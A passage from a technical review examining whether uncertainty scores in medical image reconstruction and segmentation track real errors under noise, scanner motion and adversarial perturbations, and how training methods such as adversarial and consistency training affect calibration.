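Macdonald, März and colleagues (2020), in *Interval Neural Networks as Instability Detectors for Image Reconstructions*, tested the same three scores on structures absent from the training data. One experiment used ordinary greyscale photographs and a network trained to remove Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of about a tenth of the brightness range. In one half of each of 68 test photographs, the researchers replaced this noise with salt-and-pepper noise. The other experiment inserted the silhouette of a dove into the CT images. The table gives the correlations over three runs.

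| Score | Salt-and-pepper noise | Foreign shape in CT |
|---|---|---|
| Interval width | 0.69 ± 0.006 | 0.52 ± 0.03 |
| Dropout | 0.44 ± 0.02 | 0.26 ± 0.01 |
| Predicted variance | 0.44 ± 0.01 | 0.34 ± 0.04 |

Intervals clearly have the highest correlations here, by margins much larger than the variation between runs. However, Macdonald and colleagues correlated the change in each uncertainty map with a mask that is 1 in the altered region and 0 elsewhere, not with the error, so a perfect error map can do badly on this test. For example, if salt-and-pepper noise hits a tenth of the pixels in one half of the picture and the network is wrong only at those pixels, a score that marks exactly those pixels has a correlation of 0.23 with the mask. A score that rises evenly over the whole half, including the pixels that the network restored correctly, has a correlation of 1.

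The test also uses the absolute change in the score, so a fall in uncertainty inside the altered region counts as much as a rise. It requires the uncertainty map of the unaltered image, which a hospital wouldn't have. Oala and colleagues, who report the CT half of the experiment again, acknowledge that the effect of the alteration can't be isolated this way in practice.

The intervals' lead may come partly from the units. Macdonald and colleagues define the dropout and predicted-variance scores as variances, whereas the interval score is a width. Squaring exaggerates a few large values, which weakens the correlation with a binary mask. For example, if the standard deviation rises from 0 to 1, 1, 1 and 3 in four altered pixels and stays at 0 in four unaltered ones, the correlation with the mask is 0.77 for the standard deviations but 0.52 for the variances. That drop is about as large as the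 gaps in the table. The 2021 article defines both scores as standard deviations but gives identical CT correlations, so one of the two descriptions must be wrong. The experiments show that all three scores react to unfamiliar structure, but are weak evidence that intervals indicate errors better.

### Ensembles in reconstruction

Neither study included an ensemble. *When Uncertainty Fails to Localize Error* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested one for CT with only 25 X-ray views. Its method represents a single object as a cloud of soft blobs and fits them to that object's X-ray views, rather than training a neural network on other patients. As in an ensemble of neural networks, the uncertainty score is the disagreement among separately fitted models, in this case five reconstructions.

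The median rank correlation between disagreement and error across 15 test objects was 0.849 over the whole volume but 0.199 inside the objects. The air around an object has small errors and little disagreement, and the object has more of both, so a score that only distinguishes the object from the air gets a high correlation over the whole volume. Pooling clean and noisy inputs in one test has the same effect. Zhao and colleagues cite a similar drop in prostate MRI, where uncertainty followed error much less closely within the prostate than across the whole slice. The CT correlations of Oala and colleagues appear to cover whole images, including the air around the patient, and may be inflated for the same reason.

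The squared errors of the ensemble members suggest why disagreement does so badly inside the object. Averaged over the members, the squared error splits exactly into two parts:

mean squared error of the members = squared error of their average + variance among them

The error that the members share made up 89 percent of the total inside the objects, and disagreement measures only the other 11 percent. Disagreement could still rank the errors well if it were highest where the shared error was largest, but mostly it wasn't. A predictor trained on other objects to learn where errors tend to occur, using only the reconstructed image and its geometry, reached a correlation of 0.331, compared with 0.136 for the blob model's own uncertainty score.

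Ensembles of neural networks did only slightly better in MRI. Eldaly, Figini and Alexander (2026), in *Trustworthy MRI Reconstruction via Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification with Sparsity Prior Models*, reconstructed 50 brain images from 5 to 40 percent of the usual measurements, comparing ensembles of two well-known reconstruction networks, MoDL and VarNet, with Bayesian sampling. The sampling method uses the scanner's equation, the noise and an assumption that images have few edges, and needs no training images.

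| Correlation with the error | 5% of measurements | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian sampling, edge-based | 0.748 | 0.730 | 0.702 |
| MoDL ensemble | 0.397 | 0.327 | 0.202 |
| VarNet ensemble | 0.336 | 0.278 | 0.236 |

Eldaly and colleagues suggest that the sampled uncertainty comes directly from the ambiguity of the measurements, while an ensemble's spread also includes random variation from training. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because each score predicts the errors of its own reconstruction, and errors that cluster at edges may be easier to predict. Sampling also takes 7 to 9.5 minutes per image on a laptop.

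Networks can learn a good uncertainty score for MRI if they train on actual errors. *Pixelwise Uncertainty Quantification of Accelerated MRI Reconstruction* (2026) uses quantile regression, which trains a network to output values that the correct value should exceed a chosen fraction of the time. In a test on brain images reconstructed from a quarter of the measurements, the uncertainty score had an ordinary correlation of 0.91 with the error and a rank correlation of 0.75. Both the error and the score increased when the pattern of missing measurements differed from the training pattern. The score also rose around an artificial lesion. These results are encouraging for structured degradation, although the difference between the head and the background may again explain part of the correlations.

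Random noise has been studied less in reconstruction. *QUTCC* (2025) plots a network's predicted range of values for each of ten pixels, and the ranges widen as Gaussian noise increases. In an MRI example, the network invented a structure in a region of high uncertainty. Ten pixels and one example are too few to show how closely the uncertainty follows the error.

*How Should We Evaluate Uncertainty in Accelerated MRI Reconstruction?* (2025) argues against voxel-by-voxel scores in general, because brightness in an ordinary MRI scan has no fixed unit and the variance of single voxels doesn't represent connected structures. The paper instead outlines anatomical structures in the reconstructions of an ensemble and looks at how the outlines vary. A doctor measuring a tumour needs to know how uncertain its boundary is, which is also the question in segmentation.

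### Segmenting brain tumours

In *Reliability analysis for BraTS-GoAT segmentation*, Shet, Liang and Zhang (2026) studied this question with 1,351 labelled cases from a competition that tests whether tumour segmentation works on unfamiliar patients. On 271 held-out cases, they compared a single network with an ensemble of three networks trained from different random starts. All the networks used nnU-Net, a standard program that adapts its settings to the data.

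On clean scans, the ensemble's advantage was small. The Dice score, which measures overlap with the reference outline and is 1 for a perfect match, rose by 0.003 to 0.007. The ECE for the whole tumour fell from 0.069 to 0.059, and the AUROC for detecting wrong voxels rose by 0.004 to 0.009. The ensemble outlined the enhancing tumour, the part that takes up contrast agent, more accurately, but was less accurate at the boundary of the tumour core.

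The researchers then degraded the scans in four ways:

| Corruption | Settings |
|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | σ of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20 times the standard deviation of brain brightness |
| Bias field (brightness that drifts across the image) | Peak change of 30, 50 and 80 percent |
| Blur | σ of 0.5, 0.75 and 1 voxel |
| Gamma (a change of contrast) | Exponents of 0.8 and 1.25 |

Noise and gamma hardly affected segmentation. Under the strongest bias field, the single network's Dice score fell from 0.900 to 0.882, an 18 percent increase in its shortfall from perfect overlap. Its ECE rose by about a quarter, but its average uncertainty rose by only 5 percent. Disagreement among the three networks in the ensemble rose by 23 percent under the bias field, roughly matching the increase in error, and by 31 percent under blur.

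Shet and colleagues describe the rise in the ensemble's disagreement as several times the single network's response. This overstates the difference, because disagreement is a variance and the single network's score is one minus its confidence. Taking the square root of the disagreement reduces the rises from 23 and 31 percent to about 11 and 14 percent. The ensemble's response to the bias field is then about twice the single network's, which is still a real advantage.

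An average rise of 23 percent may not be enough to recognize a bad scan. If disagreement on clean scans varies twofold from patient to patient, a rise of that size falls within normal variation. The study doesn't test how well disagreement separates corrupted cases from clean ones. Within the scans, the AUROC for detecting wrong voxels fell slightly, from about 0.87 to 0.86. The researchers measured uncertainty only in and around the predicted and true tumours. A hospital doesn't know the true outline, so it could average the score only around the predicted one and would miss whatever the network had overlooked.

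The networks' main failure was overlooking tumour. On average, they missed 1.6 to 2.5 lesions or parts of lesions per case and marked 0.3 to 1.1 that did not exist. On the competition's own validation cases, a related ensemble of five networks had Dice scores 0.05 to 0.095 lower than the single network had on the training cohorts, and it often missed small separate lesions. If every member misses a lesion with high confidence, the ensemble shows no disagreement about it. Shet and colleagues could not use the competition's data to test whether the score flagged these cases. Their study was also limited by a single split of the data, one fixed pattern of each corruption for all patients, and severity caps that they chose by looking at sample images.

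The noise in that study was too weak to do much damage, so the results show little about noise in particular. *Trustworthy Medical Segmentation* (Kaliaperumal and Kaliaperumal, 2026) tested much stronger noise, with σ from 0.15 to 1.40 on images scaled to a standard deviation of one. The strongest noise reduced one network's Dice score from 0.990 to 0.089. At the middle severity, the correlation between a slice's average dropout uncertainty and its segmentation error was 0.88 for a plain U-Net and 0.53 for a version with attention gates, which suppress parts of the image that seem irrelevant. Under the same noise, uncertainty from the same dropout method can therefore correlate with error much more strongly in one network than in a similar one. But the heads and tumours were computer-generated, and the 120 test slices came from at most ten of them, so these figures may not apply to patients.

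The type of noise also matters for eye scans. *Uncertainty-aware retinal layer segmentation in OCT through probabilistic signed distance functions* (2024) studies optical coherence tomography, which images the layers of the retina with light. The spread across 15 dropout passes and the disagreement among five networks both reacted strongly to artificial shadows and blinks, but not to other types of noise. The paper describes this as a fault, but it would be one only if the other types also caused errors.

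### Scans degraded in the scanner

All the corruptions so far came from software. *Evaluation of Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Software Ensembles for Hippocampal Segmentation* (Oliveira-Stahl, Schroder and colleagues, 2026) used scans degraded by volunteers' real movements. The scans came from the public MR-ART dataset, in which healthy adults lay still for one brain scan, nodded five times during a second and nodded ten times during a third. Neuroradiologists who didn't know which scan was which graded the images as good, medium or unusable.

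The ensemble consisted of three programs that outline the hippocampus, a part of the brain that shrinks in Alzheimer's disease. Two are neural networks, and the third matches the scan to a set of labelled brains. Programs this different should share fewer errors than copies of one network. In 100 volunteers, the ensemble's uncertainty score rose with the severity of the motion artefacts, but only weakly, with rank correlations of 0.30 to 0.36. The dataset has no expert outlines of the hippocampus, so it isn't clear whether the score was too insensitive or the programs stayed accurate under moderate motion. On other scans with expert outlines, high uncertainty flagged gross failures, but those scans were not deliberately degraded.

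Eldaly and colleagues applied Bayesian sampling to three brain scans from a 0.3-tesla machine, whose weak magnet gives a noisier signal than an ordinary hospital scanner. The uncertainty was highest near edges, as they expected, but they too lacked a clean reference, so they could not compare the uncertainty with the error.

MR-ART could supply part of the missing reference, because it includes a scan of every volunteer lying still. An expert could outline the hippocampus on that scan, and software could transfer the outline to the two scans with motion. The transfer would have to be accurate to about a voxel, which is hardest in the scans that motion has damaged most.

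## Perturbations designed to cause errors or mislead the score

Random noise rarely moves an input in the most harmful direction. For a linear output w · x with d inputs, noise of length r in a random direction typically changes the output by r‖w‖/√d, while a perturbation of the same length aligned with w changes it by r‖w‖. For a small colour photograph with 3,072 inputs, the worst change is about 55 times the typical one.

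*Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) proves a similar relation. To change the predicted label, random noise has to be about √d times as long as the shortest perturbation that changes it. The proof assumes that the boundary between classes is flat or only gently curved, and tests on deep networks closely matched the predicted relation. An attacker limited to a random one percent of directions can still find a perturbation that changes the label and is about ten times as long as the shortest. A perturbation of that length may still be invisible in a photograph.

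Like the prediction, an uncertainty score is a function of the input, so it can be just as sensitive to changes in a few directions. Tests that add Gaussian noise at increasing severity measure average behaviour and would almost never find these directions. An attacker can use them to cause a wrong prediction, and the test is then whether the score rises. An attacker can also use them to change the score itself.

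### Attacks on the prediction

Macdonald and colleagues attacked the predictions of their denoising and CT networks. For each test image, an optimizer altered the network's input to cause errors in a random 50 by 50 pixel square of the output. In the denoising task the square stayed noisy, and in CT it became much darker. The table gives the pixel-by-pixel correlation between the change in the uncertainty map and the change in the reconstruction.

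| Score | Denoising | CT |
|---|---|---|
| Interval width | 0.77 ± 0.008 | 0.56 ± 0.05 |
| Dropout | 0.20 ± 0.001 | 0.28 ± 0.02 |
| Predicted variance | 0.81 ± 0.002 | 0.48 ± 0.12 |

Interval width and predicted variance both located the damage fairly well, but dropout did much worse. In CT, interval width did better than predicted variance, but by less than the variation between runs.

As in the foreign-shape test, a fall in the score counts as much as a rise. This could matter in CT because the attack darkens the square, and intervals can narrow when the values inside a network shrink. The CT attack also did not penalize the size of the perturbation. It changed the image after filtered backprojection instead of the X-ray measurements, so the altered image may not correspond to any measurements a scanner could record.

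The most important limitation is that the optimizer did not take the score into account. An attacker who knows that a radiologist checks an uncertainty map would also try to keep the map unchanged, and this test doesn't show how the three scores would perform against that attacker. In classification, dropout has already failed against such an attacker. *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* (Ledda, Angioni and colleagues, 2023) describes a detector by Feinman and colleagues that put a threshold on the dropout variance. It caught 96 percent of attacked CIFAR-10 pictures, with one percent false alarms. Carlini and Wagner then designed an attack that also lowered the variance, and it got past the detector 98 percent of the time, although it needed large perturbations.

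An attack designed only to cause errors can also lower the uncertainty score. In *Uncertainty Quantification In Surface Landmines and UXO Classification Using MC Dropout* (2025), dropout uncertainty rose when attacks caused misclassifications. But *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (2025) found that attacks on CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, reduced both its accuracy and its entropy on most of 16 datasets. Ledda and colleagues describe a process that could produce both results. Uncertainty first rises as an attack pushes a prediction across the boundary between two classes, then falls if the attack continues and the wrong class becomes dominant. A score may therefore seem to detect attacks only because the attacks in the test stopped early.

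### Attacks on the score

An attacker can try to create false confidence, so that doubtful cases escape review, or false alarms, so that reviewers get too many cases or stop trusting the system. The attacker looks for a small change δ that minimizes or maximizes the score u(z + δ), usually with a limit ε on the change to each pixel. For pixel values from 0 to 1, a common limit is 8/255, or eight brightness steps.

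In 2023, Ledda and colleagues defined both aims but tested only attacks that create false confidence. They attacked dropout, ensembles of five networks and the distance-based method DUQ on CIFAR-10. The most effective attack on dropout and ensembles strengthened whichever class the model already predicted, so accuracy did not fall. At ε = 8/255, the variance among predictions fell to around 10⁻⁶ for the ensemble and, from a similar starting level, to around 10⁻⁴ for networks trained with dropout.

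Ledda and colleagues conclude that ensembles are the least robust of the methods, which is surprising given how well they do on corrupted photographs. But the practical difference is probably small, because the two results are standard deviations of about 0.001 and 0.01, and most users would take either as near certainty. In another test, they mixed CIFAR-10 pictures with pictures of unfamiliar classes and attacked only the unfamiliar ones. Under the strongest attacks, the models rejected familiar pictures before unfamiliar ones.

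They also attacked a segmentation network. An attack that directly lowered the variance left the edges of objects uncertain, because the predicted class has to change there. A second attack pushed every pixel towards a single class, usually the background. This removed the uncertainty at the edges too, but the attack aims to erase the object from the segmentation.

Emde, Pinto and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks*, tested attacks that change a network's confidence without changing any predicted label. On ImageNet with ε = 2/255, the strongest attack raised an ordinary network's ECE from 0.037 to 0.472. It used knowledge of the correct labels to reduce their probability, which lowers confidence in right answers and tends to raise it in wrong ones. Attacks that did not use the correct labels still raised ECE to 0.237 by only increasing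 confidence in the predicted label, and to 0.252 by only decreasing it. Accuracy stayed the same throughout, so monitoring accuracy alone would not have detected any of these attacks. The experiment also shows that an ordinary network's confidence can match its accuracy on familiar data and stop matching it after a small change to the input.

It may be easier to make a model uncertain about familiar inputs than confident about unfamiliar ones. In *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*, Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025) attacked a small Bayesian neural network trained on handwritten digits. They tried to raise its entropy on digits and lower it on pictures of letters, which were not in its training data. Raising the entropy took smaller perturbations, but at a total length of 0.5 either attack nearly removed the difference in entropy between digits and letters.

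In Bayesian linear regression, false alarms can be hard to cause. The predicted variance there is

xᵀΛ⁻¹x + σ²

where Λ grows with the amount of training data and σ² is the noise in the targets. The attacker can change only the first term, which is tiny when there are plenty of data. With just ten training points, the attack raised the variance mainly by moving inputs away from the training data. In that case the alarm is not entirely false, because the altered input really is less familiar.

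Attackers don't always need full access to the model. Arce and colleagues also attacked a Bayesian network that predicts wine quality from 11 chemical measurements, trying to shift both the predicted mean and its spread. Attacks computed on a network of a different design, or with a third of the training data, worked almost as well as attacks computed with full knowledge of the model. Only an attacker limited to the seven least informative measurements did much worse.

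### Adversarial training and what it costs

The usual defence is adversarial training, which computes attacks on the prediction during training and trains the network to classify the altered inputs correctly. It isn't designed to protect the uncertainty score. In *On the robustness of adversarial training against uncertainty attacks*, Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues (2025) tested whether it does, using 15 publicly available networks for CIFAR-10 and eight for ImageNet. They altered each picture to raise the entropy and to lower it, then measured the gap between the highest and lowest values they could reach.

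The average gap was between 0.34 and 0.92 for 14 of the CIFAR-10 networks, where the entropy can be at most 2.30. The remaining CIFAR-10 network had a gap of only 0.15, but Ledda and colleagues mark that figure as unreliable because the network has a kind of design that interferes with the gradients these attacks rely on. For ImageNet, the average gap was between 1.35 and 2.27, out of a possible 6.91. All 23 networks had adversarial training, so the comparison with an undefended network comes from segmentation. There the average gap was 0.25 with adversarial training and 2.64 without it, out of a possible 3.04. Those two networks also had different designs, so the training may not explain the whole difference.

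Adversarial training protects the score partly by making the network less confident everywhere. For a two-class problem in which the first class has a true probability z, Ledda and colleagues derive that the trained network outputs

z − β(2z − 1)

where β is the amount by which an attacker can shift the output. With z = 0.9 and β = 0.1, the network outputs 0.82, so its entropy is 0.47 instead of 0.33. The derivation assumes unlimited data and a training process that reaches equilibrium, but real networks show the same tendency. The CIFAR-10 network with the smallest reliable gap was right 86 percent of the time on clean pictures, and its average confidence was 39 points lower, at about 47 percent. Such a network would send many correct predictions for review.

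Emde and colleagues also found that adversarial training worsened calibration on clean images. On CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained network had an ECE of 0.207 without any attack, higher than the ordinary network's 0.188 under their strongest attack. The trade-off was much better on ImageNet, where adversarial training raised the ECE on clean images from 0.037 to 0.090 but kept it at or below 0.135 under attacks that raised the ordinary network's to 0.472.

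*Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) explains that an attack can make conformal prediction sets miss the correct label, or contain it but become too large to be useful. The paper also cites evidence that adversarial training makes the sets larger even on clean data.

The protection is also uneven. For one of the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, a false-confidence attack on pictures of unfamiliar classes reduced the AUROC for recognizing them from 0.84 to 0.35, well below chance. For the other five networks in that test, the AUROC fell to between 0.64 and 0.68. In *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025), an adversarially trained model that was nominally robust to standard attacks did poorly when attacks targeted its entropy.

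### Certified bounds

A failed attack doesn't prove that a better one would fail too, so certified bounds aim to cover every perturbation up to a given length. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) derives such bounds for randomized smoothing, which takes a classifier's most common answer across many noisy copies of an input. On ImageNet, the method guaranteed correct answers for 49 percent of pictures against any perturbation shorter than 0.5. Kumar and colleagues later extended it to bound the classifier's confidence as well.

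Emde and colleagues turn these bounds into a limit on the Brier score. If the label cannot change and the confidence must stay between lᵢ and hᵢ, the worst case for a right answer is the lower end and for a wrong answer the upper end:

worst Brier = (1/N) · [ Σ_right (1 − lᵢ)² + Σ_wrong hᵢ² ]

Suppose a model gives a right answer with confidence 0.9 and a wrong one with confidence 0.6. If an attack can't move the first confidence outside the range 0.7 to 0.97, or the second outside 0.4 to 0.8, it can raise the Brier score from 0.185 to at most 0.365.

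The ECE is harder to bound because a small change in confidence can move a prediction into another group. Emde and colleagues search for the worst combination of confidences and groups, but the search can miss it, so the result is only an estimate. On CIFAR-10, the estimated worst ECE was 0.11 for perturbations of length 0.05 and 0.56 for length 1. Further training against attacks on calibration reduced the 0.56 to 0.47, which is still too high for the confidence to be of much use. The same training helped only marginally on ImageNet.

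Certification also takes a lot of computation and covers only some of the pictures. Emde and colleagues classified 100,000 noisy copies of each picture. For perturbations of length 1, the best CIFAR-10 models had guaranteed correct labels for only 35 to 38 percent of pictures.

### Attack budgets and sensor noise

The perturbations in these attacks and certificates are much smaller than strong sensor noise. Changing every value in a small colour photograph by 8/255 gives a perturbation of length 1.7, while Gaussian noise with σ = 0.2 has a length of about 11. A score that resists the attack may therefore still fail in heavy noise. Ordinary noise is also unlikely to point in the harmful direction, so a score may handle it well despite failing under attack.

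Genzel, Macdonald and März (2020), in *Solving Inverse Problems With Deep Neural Networks*, compared the effects of worst-case and Gaussian noise of equal strength on more than 25 reconstruction networks. They measured reconstruction errors but no uncertainty scores. Worst-case noise caused clearly larger errors in every task. The gap was about as large for total-variation minimization, a classical method with proven error limits, so it isn't specific to neural networks. In knee MRI, strong worst-case noise made false vessel-like structures appear in the outer fat, while equally strong Gaussian noise did not impair the networks' images.

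Robustness to random noise and to attacks are connected. Cohen and colleagues' guarantees against attacks depend on how well a classifier does under Gaussian noise. Genzel and colleagues found that adding Gaussian noise to the training measurements made networks more resistant to worst-case noise. When one network was trained without it, its error rose steeply at about 15 percent worst-case noise.

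Some attacks may be undetectable by any score. Genzel and colleagues altered measurements to fool a network, then gave them to the classical method, which reconstructed the same false ellipses. The false shapes were therefore in the measurements, so a score that only checks whether a reconstruction fits its measurements would not be expected to rise. Random sensor noise is very unlikely to form such a shape.

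## Attempts to make scores hold up under noise

Genzel and colleagues made reconstruction networks more resistant to attacks by adding Gaussian noise to the training measurements. Training on noise is also the most direct way to fix an uncertainty score. A fix can bring confidence closer to accuracy on noisy inputs by making the model more accurate or less confident, but neither change necessarily makes the score better at ranking wrong predictions as less certain than correct ones.

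### Training on noisy copies

Tsiligkaridis and Tsiligkaridis (2021), in *Diverse Gaussian Noise Consistency Regularization for Robustness and Uncertainty Calibration*, train a classifier to give similar probabilities for a clean picture x and a noisy copy x + δ. The loss is

L(x, y) + λ · E[ D(p(x) ‖ p(x + δ)) ]

where L is the ordinary classification loss, D the Kullback–Leibler divergence and λ the weight of the extra term. Each copy gets Gaussian noise with a random σ between 0 and a maximum σ_max, so that the network doesn't just memorize one noise level. For weak noise, the expected divergence is about

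(σ_max² / 6) · Σₖ pₖ ‖∇ log pₖ‖²

which penalizes probabilities that change steeply with the input.

The extra term encourages the network to be less confident where noise has destroyed the information, at least for the noise levels in training. Suppose a noisy picture could equally well have started as a cat or a frog, and the network is certain about both clean versions. The average divergence is 0.69 if the network gives each class 50 percent for the noisy picture, and 2.31 if it gives one of them 99 percent.

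Tsiligkaridis and Tsiligkaridis tested the method on impulse, shot and speckle noise, and left Gaussian noise out of the averages because the network had trained on it. A second version of *Diverse Gaussian Noise Consistency Regularization for Robustness and Uncertainty Calibration* adds calibration results for Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs. The average for that dataset covers only impulse and shot noise. In the table, "Noise only" means ordinary training on noisy pictures, without the comparison to the clean ones.

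| Dataset and training | Clean accuracy | Noisy accuracy | Clean ECE | Noisy ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 94.3% | 60.3% | 0.033 | 0.293 |
| CIFAR-10, noise only | 91.6% | 89.9% | 0.042 | 0.050 |
| CIFAR-10, consistency | 93.6% | 90.9% | 0.031 | 0.039 |
| CIFAR-100, ordinary | 75.8% | 30.6% | 0.070 | 0.315 |
| CIFAR-100, noise only | 67.8% | 65.5% | 0.103 | 0.108 |
| CIFAR-100, consistency | 72.8% | 68.4% | 0.054 | 0.078 |
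| Tiny-ImageNet, ordinary | 59.1% | 24.5% | 0.090 | 0.257 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, noise only | 51.3% | 37.3% | 0.095 | 0.148 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, consistency | 56.0% | 39.5% | 0.085 | 0.142 |

The improvement in ECE comes from higher accuracy. If a network is overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. On noisy CIFAR-10 pictures, that gives about 90 percent for the ordinary network and about 95 percent for the consistency network, so training on noise raised accuracy by 31 points and also made the network slightly more confident. The paper doesn't report an AUROC for detecting errors, so it's unclear whether the network got better at ranking correct predictions above wrong ones.

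The ordinary network's low accuracy under Gaussian noise looks realistic. It averaged 48.1 percent on CIFAR-10 over all five noise severities, and the ensemble that Sarhangzadeh and colleagues tested in 2026 averaged a similar 48.0 percent over severities 1, 3 and 5.

The test noise closely resembled the training noise, since none of these types has a spatial pattern. With a different network, DenseNet-121, consistency training raised CIFAR-10 accuracy by 30 points on noise but only about 6 on the other corruptions. The researchers also chose λ and σ_max for high accuracy on the noisy test pictures. This makes the results somewhat optimistic, but the gains are too large for this choice alone to explain them.

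Adversarial training gave better-calibrated confidence on noisy images than consistency training, with a lower ECE on all three datasets. On Tiny-ImageNet, its ECE was 0.020, compared with 0.142 for consistency training. But its accuracy on noisy images was 11 to 18 points lower.

### Rewarding doubt about wrong answers

Krishnan and Tickoo (2020), in *Improving model calibration with accuracy versus uncertainty optimization*, train the uncertainty score directly. They sort predictions into four groups: accurate and certain (AC), accurate and uncertain (AU), inaccurate and certain (IC), and inaccurate and uncertain (IU). The dividing line is midway between the average uncertainty of right predictions and that of wrong ones early in training. With n for the size of each group, they add this term to the ordinary loss:

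log(1 + (n_AU + n_IC) / (n_AC + n_IU))

Suppose that of 100 predictions, 70 are accurate and certain (AC), 10 are accurate but uncertain (AU), 15 are inaccurate but certain (IC), and 5 are inaccurate and uncertain (IU). The loss term is log(1 + (AU + IC)/(AC + IU)) = log(1 + 25/75) = 0.29. If ten of the confident mistakes become uncertain, it falls to log(1 + 15/85) = 0.16.

Training needs a loss that changes smoothly, so Krishnan and Tickoo replace the counts with sums of weights. A confident mistake with confidence p and entropy u contributes

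(1 − p)(1 − tanh u)

to n_IC. With two classes, this is 0.108 at a confidence of 0.8 but only 0.009 at 0.99. The penalty thus shrinks as the mistake becomes more confident, which is the reverse of what the method is for, and the ordinary loss has to deal with the worst mistakes.

The networks trained only on clean pictures, so all 16 corruptions in the test were new to them, which makes the test harder than the one for consistency training. The main experiments add the term to mean-field variational inference. The table gives averages over the corruptions at severity 5.

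| Method | CIFAR-10 ECE | CIFAR-10 Brier | ImageNet ECE | ImageNet Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-field | 0.239 | 0.702 | 0.119 | 0.922 |
| Mean-field with the new term | 0.137 | 0.646 | 0.054 | 0.900 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.161 | 0.639 | 0.088 | 0.888 |

The new loss term clearly improves the mean-field network's calibration, giving it a lower ECE than the ensemble on both datasets. The ensemble still has the better Brier score, so its probabilities are slightly better overall. It also needs no new loss. The mean-field network needs only one training run, but it needs many passes.

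The gain is smaller for a plain network. On CIFAR-10, the term lowered the plain network's ECE from 0.046 to 0.034 on clean images and from 0.315 to 0.232 at severity 5. Ordinary temperature scaling, fitted on clean images, did better at severity 5, lowering ECE to 0.199, according to the paper's appendix. Krishnan and Tickoo leave temperature scaling out of their table for plain networks.

Some of their plots show how well uncertainty ranks predictions. Under blur and noise at severity 3, wrong predictions were more often uncertain with the new term than with other methods, and confident predictions were more often right. The AUROC figures instead measure how well uncertainty separates clean pictures from blurred ones. On CIFAR-10, AUROC rose from 0.859 to 0.955.

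### Treating the input as uncertain

Neither kind of training tells the network how noisy a particular input is. Valdenegro-Toro and Zullich's networks received the noise level as an extra input and mostly learned little from it. A calculation can use the noise level without any learning. If each input has independent noise with standard deviation σ, the variance of the output is approximately

σ² Σ (∂f/∂xⱼ)²

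For the neuron with weights (1, −1) and σ = 0.5, the calculated variance is 0.25 × (1² + (−1)²) = 0.5, exactly the mean squared error that the noise adds. Dropout at a rate of 0.1 captured a ninth of this added error, and the two-member ensemble a hundredth. The calculated variance is zero for clean inputs and rises by the right amount at any noise level. For a linear neuron, it is the same for every input, so it can't rank errors within a noise level. In a nonlinear network, the slopes differ between inputs, so the variance can differ too.

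The slope formula fails where a ReLU has set the output to zero. *Lightweight Probabilistic Deep Networks* (Gast and Roth, 2018) instead passes a mean and a variance through every layer, a method called assumed density filtering. In the earlier ReLU example, noise of (−1, 0.5) produced a squared error of 1 while the dropout, ensemble and interval scores all fell to zero. Passing the variance through the ReLU gives 0.06, which is still far too low but no longer implies certainty. *Feed-forward Uncertainty Propagation in Belief and Neural Networks* (Shekhovtsov, Flach and Busta, 2018) tested a trained image classifier with Gaussian noise and found that passing on both mean and variance matched simulated outputs better than passing on the mean alone.

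Common versions of the method treat the units in a layer as unrelated. As in interval arithmetic, this can make the result too large when the units are related. *Assumed Density Filtering and Smoothing with Neural Network Surrogate Models* (2025) uses exact formulas for a single layer, including the relations between its outputs, but notes that accurate propagation through a deep network is #P-hard, which means it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logic puzzle. Large networks therefore need approximations.

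The user also has to supply the noise level. *A General Framework for Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning* (2019) takes it from hardware specifications or measurements of the sensor. *Uncertainty-aware deep learning for digital twin-driven monitoring* (2023), a study of fault detection in power lines, warns that the noise variance can change over time and differ between the entries of one sample. If the user sets the neuron's σ to 0.1 when the true value is 0.5, the score is 0.02 instead of 0.5.

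Errors-in-variables models allow for input noise during training as well:

x = ζ + ε_x, y = f(ζ) + ε_y

Here ζ is the unobserved true input. To make a prediction, the model draws many possible values of ζ around the observed x and runs them through the network with different dropout patterns. The score is the spread of the results. *Errors-in-Variables for deep learning* tested this on a curve with one input and a polynomial-based function with five, using the same input noise in training and testing. The table shows how often nominal 95 percent intervals contained the noise-free answer.

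| Input noise | Curve, with input noise model | Curve, without | Polynomial, with | Polynomial, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 97% | 90% | 96% | 80% |
| 0.07 | 93% | 82% | 92% | 63% |
| 0.10 | 91% | 72% | 79% | 42% |

The new model improved coverage, but its prediction error was almost unchanged on the curve and slightly higher on the polynomial. The paper says that the uncertainty increased but doesn't report interval widths, so readers can't tell from the table whether the intervals widened most for the inputs with the largest errors. The comparison also favours the new model, because the other model's intervals include only the dropout spread and don't account for noise. A 2023 conference abstract, also titled *Errors-in-Variables for deep learning*, reports more accurate image classification but gives no figures.

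The researchers had to fix the ratio of input noise to output noise in advance, because otherwise the model often learned an input noise of zero. They could choose a suitable ratio because they had added the noise themselves. Someone with real data would have to guess the ratio, and a clean input would get the same extra uncertainty as a noisy one unless the user knew it was clean.

*DnNP* trains a network to infer the true input before predicting. In one experiment, it estimated fine-particle pollution at locations between 34 sensors in a Massachusetts town, with the noise level taken from the manufacturer's accuracy figures. When humidity was the noisy input, the typical prediction error fell from 0.457 to 0.320 and the negative log-likelihood from 1.098 to 0.296. On artificial curves, assuming half or double the true noise level made little difference to either measure. These results suggest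 a rough estimate of the noise level may be enough.

However, handling noise probably did not cause all of the improvement. The stated sensor error is 1.8 percentage points of humidity, and the paper describes the noise as small compared with the spread of the data. In another of its experiments, the models complete pictures of digits from a few pixels whose positions are noisy. Moving the pixels by an average of 0.02 pixel widths cut the standard model's accuracy from 71 to 21 percent, while *DnNP* reached 66 percent. Such a tiny shift should hardly matter, so the standard model probably had some other problem in training, and the comparison may overstate the benefit of modelling the noise.

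### Recalibrating on corrupted data

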